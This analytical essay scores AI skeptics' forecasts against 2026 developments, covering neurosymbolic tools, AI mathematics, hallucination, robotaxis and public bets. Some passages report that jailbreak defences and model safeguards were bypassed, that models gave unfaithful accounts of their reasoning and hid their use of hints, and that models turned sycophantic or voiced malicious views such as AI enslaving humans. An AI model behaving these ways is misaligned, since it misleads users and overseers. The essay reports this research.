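A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbol manipulation, but people use the term for very different arrangements. Suppose a system has to multiply 17 by 24. Its designers could build a multiplier into the network. Or the network could write a line of code, 17 * 24, for a separate program to run. Or the network could work through the steps itself, writing 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. In this third case the symbols are only text, and only training makes the network follow the rules of arithmetic.

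The first arrangement is closest to what Marcus meant by microprocessor-like operations, but it is still rare. The review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) reports few to no examples of a symbolic module inside a neural system. The second arrangement is now widespread. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write that symbolic methods are "already central" to developing the leading models, both as tools and as a source of feedback in training.

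In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that purely neural models have limitations that may be impossible to fix, such as being unable to guarantee that an answer obeys a constraint. They count code interpreters as neurosymbolic. In a footnote, they acknowledge a debate over whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, but they write, "We gloss over the point here". Much of the dispute depends on that point, because if running ordinary code is enough, almost any network connected to a computer qualifies as neurosymbolic.

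### Two routes to an Olympiad medal

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, fits Marcus's 2018 division of labor well. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules of geometry to derive everything it can from a diagram. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model adds a point or line, and the engine runs again. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. The engine alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and GPT-4 alone solved none. The engine also generated the language model's 100 million training examples.

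AlphaProof relies more on its neural network, which proposes proof steps in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reinforcement learning rewards the network for proofs that Lean accepts. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some of the proofs took up to three days. Belle and Marcus use these systems as their main example of neurosymbolic success.

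A year later, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold-medal score. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI said its model had no tools. The company Harmonic also solved five with a system that writes its proofs in Lean.

The prose results are evidence against Belle and Marcus's claim that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". Their case study ends with the 2024 systems. A skeptic could reply that programs probably graded some of the models' practice answers during training, but under the scoring rules that still counts as working without symbols.

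### Scores with and without tools

Developers often report results with and without tools, and the difference is the most direct measure of what tools add. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be hard for AI.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4, 2023 | 42% | 70% |
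| AIME 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 89% | 98% |
| AIME 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 95% | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 40% | 53% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 44% | 51% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 57% | 65% |

In 2023, running code greatly improved models' results in mathematics. By late 2025, models could do nearly all of these calculations in writing, without running code, though scores close to 100% leave little room for tools to help. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools still added 7 to 13 points. These tools include web search, so some of the gain comes from looking up facts rather than applying rules. Mythos Preview scored higher without tools than Opus 4.6 had with them two months earlier.

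Tests like these probably understate the value of tools in other work. When models added very long numbers, for example, only the one that could run code stayed accurate. In software, the obvious way to check whether a program works is to run it, as human programmers do.

### Who did the mathematics of 2026?

In March, Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth as saying that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem Knuth had been working on for several weeks. Claude found its solution by writing and running small programs, and Knuth proved that it works. In July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial functions can be reversed. Several independent mathematicians verified the disproof.

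In August, Anthropic described a new result about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Claude wrote a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians checked it while Claude and another employee produced a version in Lean, a proof checker. Quanta Magazine reports that later that month Alpöge announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere in a nearly 100-page paper written using Claude. In the zeta case, at least, Lean confirmed a result that Claude had already found.

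Lean played a much bigger part in two other projects. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents wrote everything else and checked one another's statements. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the achievement was a proof that a computer could check.

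The other project was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Armstrong's team had chosen it in 2014 as an example of a problem that needs insight. Alpöge published a proof on November 20, 2026. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which adapts a method that had worked for a related problem about curves. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, including some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

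Lean did not supply that idea, but it is hard to see how the project could have succeeded without a checker. Suppose a model gets each lemma right 99.999% of the time and nobody checks its work. The chance that all 819,000 are right is

0.99999^819,000 ≈ 0.03%

The checker identifies which lemmas failed, so the model can try them again. Readers also need the checker, since nobody can review 250,000 pages in a reasonable time.

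A checker guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, so people still have to check that it is the right statement. In an example from Marra and colleagues, a network sees three images of digits, and the only rule is that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by calling every image a zero. To rule out a similar mistake with the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem matched the standard definition in its shared library, according to *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), an article on the Chinese science news site 科学网. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof.

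### Claude Code

Marcus's favorite example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked in 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points and calls it classical symbolic AI. He writes that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. In a post that May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and called the product's success "complete vindication".

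The leak shows that Claude Code contains a lot of conventional software, but not that this software makes it good. Long chains of if-then rules are common in large programs, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic part "a mess". A better test is to keep the surrounding software fixed and change the model. The SWE-bench team, which created a benchmark of real software bugs, did this with an agent program of about 100 lines that does little more than pass the model's commands to the computer. The program fixed 22% of the bugs with GPT-4o and 74% with Claude Opus 4.5, released a year later. Anthropic reported 81% for the same model with its own setup.

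Most of that improvement therefore came from the model, and a good coding agent doesn't need half a million lines of symbolic code. But even the 100-line program let the model run code, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model would do without any tools.

### What connectionists wrote in 1986

Connectionists, the researchers who championed neural networks in the 1980s, had their own explanation of how a network could do formal reasoning. In October 2026 Andrew Lampinen, who had led the DeepMind study of agents that learned to experiment, was among those who argued that networks using external symbol systems reason in the way the connectionists had described.

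In the 1986 books on parallel distributed processing that they edited, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, writing with Hinton and Paul Smolensky, pointed out that hardly anyone can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer. People write the numbers down, do one step small enough to see at a glance, write down the result, and look again. The symbols are on the paper, and the mind needs only to recognize patterns and learn what to write next.

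This describes a reasoning model very well, and it fits the 2025 Olympiad results better than Marcus's division of labor does. It fits code interpreters less well. A person multiplying with a pencil still has to do each step, whereas an interpreter applies the rule itself and gets it right every time, so Marcus deserves some credit on that point.

Marcus also had real opponents. The same books called symbols "not of the essence" of human computation. Marcus recalled in 2022 that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had called in 2015 for replacing rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions with operations on large vectors. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton still thinks that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake", according to Scientific American. Marcus (2026) complained that people would soon forget they had argued against neurosymbolic tools.

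### Which version of the claim came true?

The most capable systems now combine neural networks with symbolic tools, as Marcus said they would. This was one of several claims he made in 2018 and 2020, and it is the one he now emphasizes. The tools matter most when a task is long and exact and a computer can check the result.

Models have reached the Olympiad gold-medal standard working in prose, so the claim that networks can't reason at a high level without symbolic tools has failed. In 2022 Marcus argued that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", so he could count a network that learns to handle symbols as neurosymbolic. But in the same essay he placed current deep learning among the systems that can't reliably acquire that machinery, so it's hard to give him credit when networks learn it.

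The rest of the 2020 programme has fared worst. He says in the Claude Code essay that only the first of its four parts has come to pass, though he expects the other three in time. Developers have not given the leading models explicit knowledge bases, separate reasoning mechanisms or hand-designed cognitive models, yet these models no longer resemble GPT-2. They may have learned rough versions of some of these, which would support his view of what intelligence requires but not his view of how to build it. It is still unclear whether AI needs the other three parts to become as dependable as he wanted.

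## Which of the skeptics' warnings held up?

The skeptics' warnings about dependability have held up best. Deep learning still needs enormous amounts of data, and models still make mistakes on long, repetitive problems. In his 2018 list, Marcus also warned that people could not fully trust a network's answers, see how it reached them, rely on it in a changing world, or guarantee what it would do next. The same month, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made separate predictions about cars and robots and put dates on them.

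### Invented facts

When Marcus wrote that deep learning's answers "often cannot be fully trusted", most of his examples were misread images. The more familiar complaint now is hallucination, in which a language model states something false but plausible, such as the details of a court case that never took place.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two causes, one of them statistical. Unlike spelling, the birthdays of obscure people follow no pattern, so a model trained on very few mentions of someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

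The other cause is the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai's team proposes announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is then

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

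The average score from guessing is above zero only if the chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a guess with a 50% chance of being right loses one point on average.

OpenAI's own results suggest that this matters a lot. On a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. A small version of the newer GPT-5 got about as many right, 22%, but only about a third as many wrong, 26%, and declined 52%. Not every developer had reduced guessing in this way. In November 2025 the firm Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of its test questions correctly, more than any other model, but gave false answers to 88% of the rest instead of declining. Its false answers covered about 41% of all the questions. The questions were deliberately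 hard, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two further explanations for hallucination. Human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their judgements can reward agreeable falsehoods. The other explanation is a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some possible questions. The proof doesn't show how often these errors must occur, though, and a model can avoid many of them by declining to answer.

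Letting a model look things up reduces its hallucinations, but not enough. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026). A British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases that month (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

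Marcus's warning about trust has held. The cases show that fake citations are still common enough to burden the courts more than three years after the first well-known case. The threefold rise in under ten months doesn't show that models got worse, since more people use them in court, more judges look for fakes, and Charlotin does not try to count every fake citation.

### Inputs designed to fool a network

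Marcus also wrote that networks were "easily fooled". Researchers had made them mistake lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Four years after researchers discovered the weakness, he wrote, "no robust solution has been found."

Nobody has yet found a complete defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A network's output depends on thousands of input numbers at once, so many changes that are each too small for a person to notice can add up to a different answer. In one standard test, an attacker may change every pixel of a small photograph by up to about 3% of its range. The best defended networks of 2024 still classified only about three-quarters of the altered pictures correctly, compared with over 90% of the originals.

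Language models have the same weakness in another form, because people can word requests so that a model ignores its developer's rules. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences. The original papers had reported that most of these defences stopped almost all attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers got through most of them more than 90% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this had become harder. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards and over 7 hours for a model released six months later.

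An attacker can also keep trying. If a defence stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 gets through is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

So a defence can look excellent on average and still fail against someone determined. This warning has held too.

### When the world changes

Marcus's eighth concern was that deep learning works best in stable worlds such as Go, whose rules never change, and less well in politics or economics. His example was Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches and did well until it missed the peak of the 2013 season.

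Weather forecasting provides a cleaner test, because deep networks now rival the best conventional forecasts there. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all the strong tropical cyclones from one network's training data and then tested it on the strongest kind, which it badly underestimated. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the network could still forecast strong storms there by using what it had learned from other oceans. The first result fits Marcus's idea that networks can fill in between examples but can't go beyond them. The second shows that networks can sometimes handle cases a person would consider beyond their examples.

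Marcus's cautiously worded warning about stability has held up. Language models can now search the web, which helps when only the facts have changed. But their connection strengths still stay fixed after training, and they still make errors on unfamiliar formats.

### Opacity and guarantees

In 2018 Marcus called neural networks "something of a black box." A programmer could read a variable's name in an ordinary program, but could identify a number inside a network only by its position. Marcus thought it was unclear how much this would matter in the long run.

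Researchers can now see a fair amount of what happens inside deep learning models. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model produced particular answers. They found that the model tended by default to decline questions about people, and that recognizing a name suppressed this tendency. When the model recognized a name but knew little else about the person, recognition could still suppress the tendency, and the model hallucinated an answer.

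They also found that the model added two-digit numbers along two paths at once, one for the rough size of the answer and one for the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. So a model's explanation of how it got an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. In another Anthropic experiment that year, researchers slipped hints into questions given to a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

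The tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that the Anthropic researchers tried, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. That is progress since 2018, but it falls far short of what a bank or a hospital needs to know why a model made each decision. The warning that deep learning is opaque has held up, although "black box" is now too strong a term.

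Marcus's tenth concern, the lack of engineering guarantees, follows partly from this one. He cited the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, who had pointed out that engineers build an aircraft engine from parts whose performance they can guarantee, and that machine learning has no equivalent.

An engineer who changes one part of an ordinary program can usually work out which other parts depend on it. Skeptics warned that deep learning offered no comparable method, and nobody yet has one for large networks. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its usual tests, then withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humans. It gave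 such answers about 20% of the time on the questions the researchers had selected, while the original model never did.

Marcus's warning has held for the network itself, but engineers can sometimes guarantee its output. A proof checker, for example, accepts only valid proofs, however the network found them. Brooks made a similar point in March 2025, when he predicted that developers would surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". This approach works where someone can write down what a correct answer looks like.

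### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and used to direct MIT's AI laboratory. On January 1, 2018, he posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had "held up pretty well", though they were a little too optimistic overall. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared several of them correct early.

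Most of the predictions are that a development will come "no earlier than" a certain date. This form suits a skeptic because the prediction fails only if the development comes early, and is correct even if it never comes. The table marks predictions whose dates have not yet passed as open, unless they have already failed.

| Brooks's prediction | His date | State in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
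| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | 5 cities at the end of 2025, 14 by September 2026 | Held |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 14 cities | Open, likely to hold |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Running in San Francisco since 2024 | Failed |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None by summer 2026, according to Brooks | Held |
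| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | None | Open, likely to hold |
| Deployed robots that carry packages from the van to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | None | Open, likely to hold |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, which are deep learning | Open |

Brooks's clearest miss is his prediction about driverless taxis that can go anywhere. He concedes that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he does not count the prediction as a failure, because the cars call on remote staff when they get stuck, and he argues that everyone in 2018 understood "driverless" to exclude this. He also complains that Waymo rarely drops him right at his house.

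This defence has some merit, since remote help departs from what companies were promising. But in the summer of 2026 he decided that services with remote helpers would count towards his 50-city prediction, which he expects to win anyway. Under the same rule, his 2032 prediction was wrong by eight years.

He also counts large language models as the "next big thing" he foresaw. He admits he had no idea what it would be, and in early 2023 he thought it might be neurosymbolic AI. But he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and he himself describes language models as built on deep networks, so they don't qualify.

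In other cases he was too hopeful. He thought there might be a lab demonstration of door-to-door delivery by 2025, and now doubts there will be one this decade. He also expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in wide use by 2025, and later judged that prediction too optimistic. His judgment seems slightly harsh, because ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations from April 2025, though this is far from the continuous memory he had in mind.

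### Cars and robots in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some American cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that Waymo was operating in 14 cities. Brooks had expected it to reach ten by the end of the year. In October, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five of its markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

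Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed figures published by California's regulator. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in the state in September. Over the third quarter, remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, which is about 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. Brooks had written that people believed remote help was needed every few miles. The difference is large, though the two figures may not measure the same thing, since a car might also request help without stopping.

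Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. The company compiled these figures itself and had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo stopped driving for more than two months in 2026 after several safety incidents. Still, the figures cover 271 million miles, and the gap is too big for these problems to explain easily.

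The remaining failures are the kind the skeptics described. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks had seen a smaller version of the problem a few weeks earlier. Outside his house, a Waymo kept trying to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back, and he had to walk toward the car to turn it away. He thought any human driver would have seen what was going on and turned around.

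Household robots are much further behind. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, a better result than Brooks's scorecard would suggest. But those robots can't climb a step, and his prediction included steps. Later that year the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid and said remote operators would guide it through chores it had not learned. Brooks wrote in summer 2026 that the homes in such companies' demonstrations were "movie sets" with wide, clear walkways. He has a stake in this as the founder of a rival robotics company, but he also has experience with real homes, where one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots.

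### What did the predictive work?

Marcus's theory may not explain why some of his warnings held up. He proposed a single cause for deep networks' need for large amounts of data, the ease of fooling them, and their trouble with open-ended inference and transfer. If he was right, the four problems should have persisted or disappeared more or less together, but they didn't. Networks still need a great deal of data and people can still fool them, while open-ended inference is now routine and transfer has greatly improved.

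A fault that has resisted years of hard work will probably last a while longer, and that simpler rule would have predicted about as well as the skeptics' arguments did. Engineers building these systems could see the same faults. Google researchers discovered how easily networks are fooled, and others at Google wrote the paper on hidden maintenance costs that Marcus cited for his tenth concern. Since enthusiasts and skeptics both knew about these problems, their persistence is weak evidence of which side understood deep learning better.

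The lack of guarantees follows from a more modest theory than Marcus's. Training adjusts a network until it does well on examples, but the examples don't specify what it should do on other inputs. This would be true even of a network that reasons well.

Marcus deserves more credit for predicting hallucination. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that the networks of the time had no separate record for each individual. If one learned that his Aunt Esther had won the lottery, it would tend to conclude that people like her had won too. Language models make very similar errors, and he described them two decades before most people had seen one. His theory was less accurate about the remedy. He thought explicit records of individuals had to be built in, but OpenAI cut its error rate by training a model to decline more often.

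Brooks relied more on experience of how slowly machines spread than on a theory of networks. He thinks people go wrong by confusing the speeds of research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment. His results fit this quite well. He was about right on how many cities would have driverless taxis, which depends on permits, vehicles and money as much as on software. But his date for when one city would have a good service was eight years too late. His judgement of what home robots themselves could do has been right so far.

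### Whether the warnings mattered

A common reply to these warnings is that a machine doesn't have to be perfect. Waymo's cars need help on about one ride in 25 and can't be trusted to handle every blackout, but people take tens of thousands of rides a day in them. In 2018 Marcus worried that driverless cars might disappoint by "proving unsafe when rolled out at scale", or by never achieving full autonomy. The second worry has held up so far, if remote help counts against autonomy, but the service has kept growing.

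The reply works best where checking is quick. If a model's draft saves a lawyer six hours and checking every citation takes two, the lawyer still saves four hours, even if every draft contains a fake case. The lawyers in Charlotin's database mostly got into trouble because they didn't check.

Using an unreliable model and checking its output works much less well where checking takes as long as doing the job, or where someone is trying to make the model fail. A bank can learn very little from a model's average error rate about how it will perform against an attacker who can try 10,000 times. Checking also comes too late if a robot has already dropped an elderly person, which may be part of the reason care robots are so far behind chatbots.

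## How did the skeptics' bets and dated predictions compare with everyone else's?

Brooks was unusual among skeptics in dating his predictions from the start. Marcus began dating his and betting money on them in 2022. Optimists, AI researchers and professional forecasters have also made dated predictions, so their records can be compared with the skeptics', though the result depends a lot on which predictions one picks.

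### The offer to Musk and the bet with Brundage

At the end of May 2022, Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus's open letter offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. For Musk to win, AI would have to do at least three of five things: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and translate arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that other experts raised the pot to $500,000 within days. Musk never replied, so no bet was made.

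Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out the bet's ten tasks in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage kept four tasks from Marcus's earlier offer, dropped the cooking task, and added six. The new tasks were to write biographies without obvious hallucinations, learn almost any new video game within hours, write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, and make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks.

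At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if his chance of winning, p, satisfies

p × 2,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000

so p has to be above 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance of being right. He added that readers should not infer his own beliefs from the odds, which is reasonable, since nobody turns down a good price. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* page gave Brundage a 17% chance.

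Brundage's bet is hard to win because three of the ten tasks are the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel ones, and he would lose even if AI did all seven of the others. Metaculus forecasters rated Marcus's chances much lower on the Musk offer, which has no tasks of that sort. They gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of the tasks Marcus proposed before 2030.

### How many of the ten can AI do?

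In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote on September 2, 2026, that the number of the ten tasks that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". After GPT-6 Astra came out later that month, he repeated in a post, quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of them. But under the bet's rules, judges should not fail a task merely because nobody has built a system for it. An untried task may count as solved if they decide that building such a system is feasible for roughly a million dollars of computation and ten person-weeks of work.

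Answering questions about novels is probably the everyday task that AI is closest to meeting. In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 mostly recent novels, each pair containing a true claim and a slightly altered false one. GPT-4o, the best model tested, judged both claims correctly in 56% of pairs, compared with about 97% for human readers. Models have improved a lot since. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts with verdicts, says AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task by the end of 2025. But the bet doesn't define "reliably", and even the human readers made mistakes on about 3% of pairs.

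The film task seems open. It is harder because the system has to follow two hours of pictures and sound and know when to laugh. In 2025, models had trouble spotting impossible events in videos, but that matters less here because following a plot rarely depends on it.

The growing number of fake citations in court filings is weak evidence about the legal task, because most came from drafts that nobody had checked. The bet allows some tailoring, so a team could have a program look up every citation in a legal database and return the draft for revision if a case doesn't exist. That would catch invented cases, but not real cases that the brief misdescribes, and the judges would still have to find the brief persuasive.

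Whether AI has done the programming task depends on how strictly one reads "bug-free". In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had written a C compiler that could build the Linux operating system. At about 100,000 lines, it was ten times the required length. The compiler still had bugs, and fixing one often broke something else. But very few people could write 10,000 lines without a bug either. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* gives a rate of about 0.5 defects per 1,000 lines for Microsoft's released products, which comes to five in a program of that length.

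Formalizing proofs is where "approximately zero" looks most doubtful. Anthropic's agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. In January 2026 Josef Urban, a specialist in automated reasoning, described a project in which a language model had formalized a large part of a standard topology textbook, most of it in two weeks on a subscription costing about $100. The remaining obstacle is the word "arbitrary". After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the challenge, Marcus and Brundage added a footnote that defines success as 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics, with limits on how much outside material each paper relies on. A system that formalizes 95% of such papers would pass with probability

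0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

and one that formalizes 99% would pass about 82% of the time. So a system could be extremely useful to mathematicians and still probably fail.

One of the remaining tasks involves video games. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to it, but those games are small, and Marcus asked for almost any game. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is the best candidate for a Nobel-caliber discovery, though mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the judges would have to decide how much Alpöge's involvement matters. There is no comparable candidate for the Pulitzer or Oscar tasks.

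The bet is therefore still open. Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks to win, and he has a year left. Marcus's count was defensible in September if he counted only tasks that someone had publicly completed exactly as specified. By December, two or three were probably feasible under the bet's terms, and several more were arguable.

### Skeptics who paid up

Two other doubters also lost a bet early, as Scott Alexander's opponent did on image composition. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet against people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu that December.

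Besiroglu then bet $250 against Litt's $750 that by 2030 AI would be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals in the field. They made the bet in March 2025, and Litt conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced a set of new results. No AI had yet produced such a paper, but Litt expected one very soon.

He explained his bet in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. In 2025 he had noticed that models knew far more mathematics than any person but did not do the research a person with that knowledge would do, so they seemed to lack some abilities. Some of these were easier to acquire than he had expected, and others were unnecessary. He thinks the models still lack many human skills but make up for them with superhuman ones. He also said their good work covers only a small part of what mathematicians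 do.

### Marcus's yearly predictions

Marcus also makes predictions for the year ahead. Early in 2024 he predicted that the year would bring several models at about GPT-4's level, price wars, no robust solution to hallucination, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He was right about all of these. He also predicted no massive advance, which looked right until OpenAI introduced reasoning models that September, so that prediction was at best partly correct.

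For 2025 he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten Brundage tasks, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this correct. For 2026 he predicted that humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product", which also seems likely to hold.

Marcus's worst recent miss was about mathematics. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. Marcus called a forecast of Schmidt's from that July "pure fantasy", according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A year later, AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. When OpenAI released a large batch of more results in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that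 the company had not disclosed its method or its failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI or might just exploit a computer's ability to check proofs. How far the ability extends is a fair question, but it is separate from his earlier claim that Schmidt's forecast was fantasy.

Marcus has also expected the AI boom to collapse financially. In early November 2026, after a sharp fall in the markets, he wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped". It is too early to say whether it has.

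Most of the predictions Marcus got right say that a known fault will still exist in twelve months or that a grand goal will remain out of reach. Anyone who repeats such predictions every year will be right until the fault is fixed or the goal is reached. Still, Marcus was right when Musk and others were publicly predicting the opposite.

### The 2,218 claims

The biggest attempt to score Marcus covers the 474 posts he had published on his newsletter since May 2022. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims and compare them with the evidence as of March 2, 2026. By this count, Marcus was right more often than wrong. He did best on specific technical criticisms, such as security weaknesses, and badly on predictions that the bubble would burst.

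This is weaker evidence than the size of the data set suggests. Language models gave all the verdicts, and no person verified them. In a discussion on frontpage, the compiler said that the main scores came from Claude's judgement, without a published table of evidence for each claim. A second set of scores, from ChatGPT, relied on AI companies' documentation, and one commenter asked why a company's blog would confirm a criticism of the company. The compiler also conceded that having a language model judge claims about language models is circular, and invited people to check the data.

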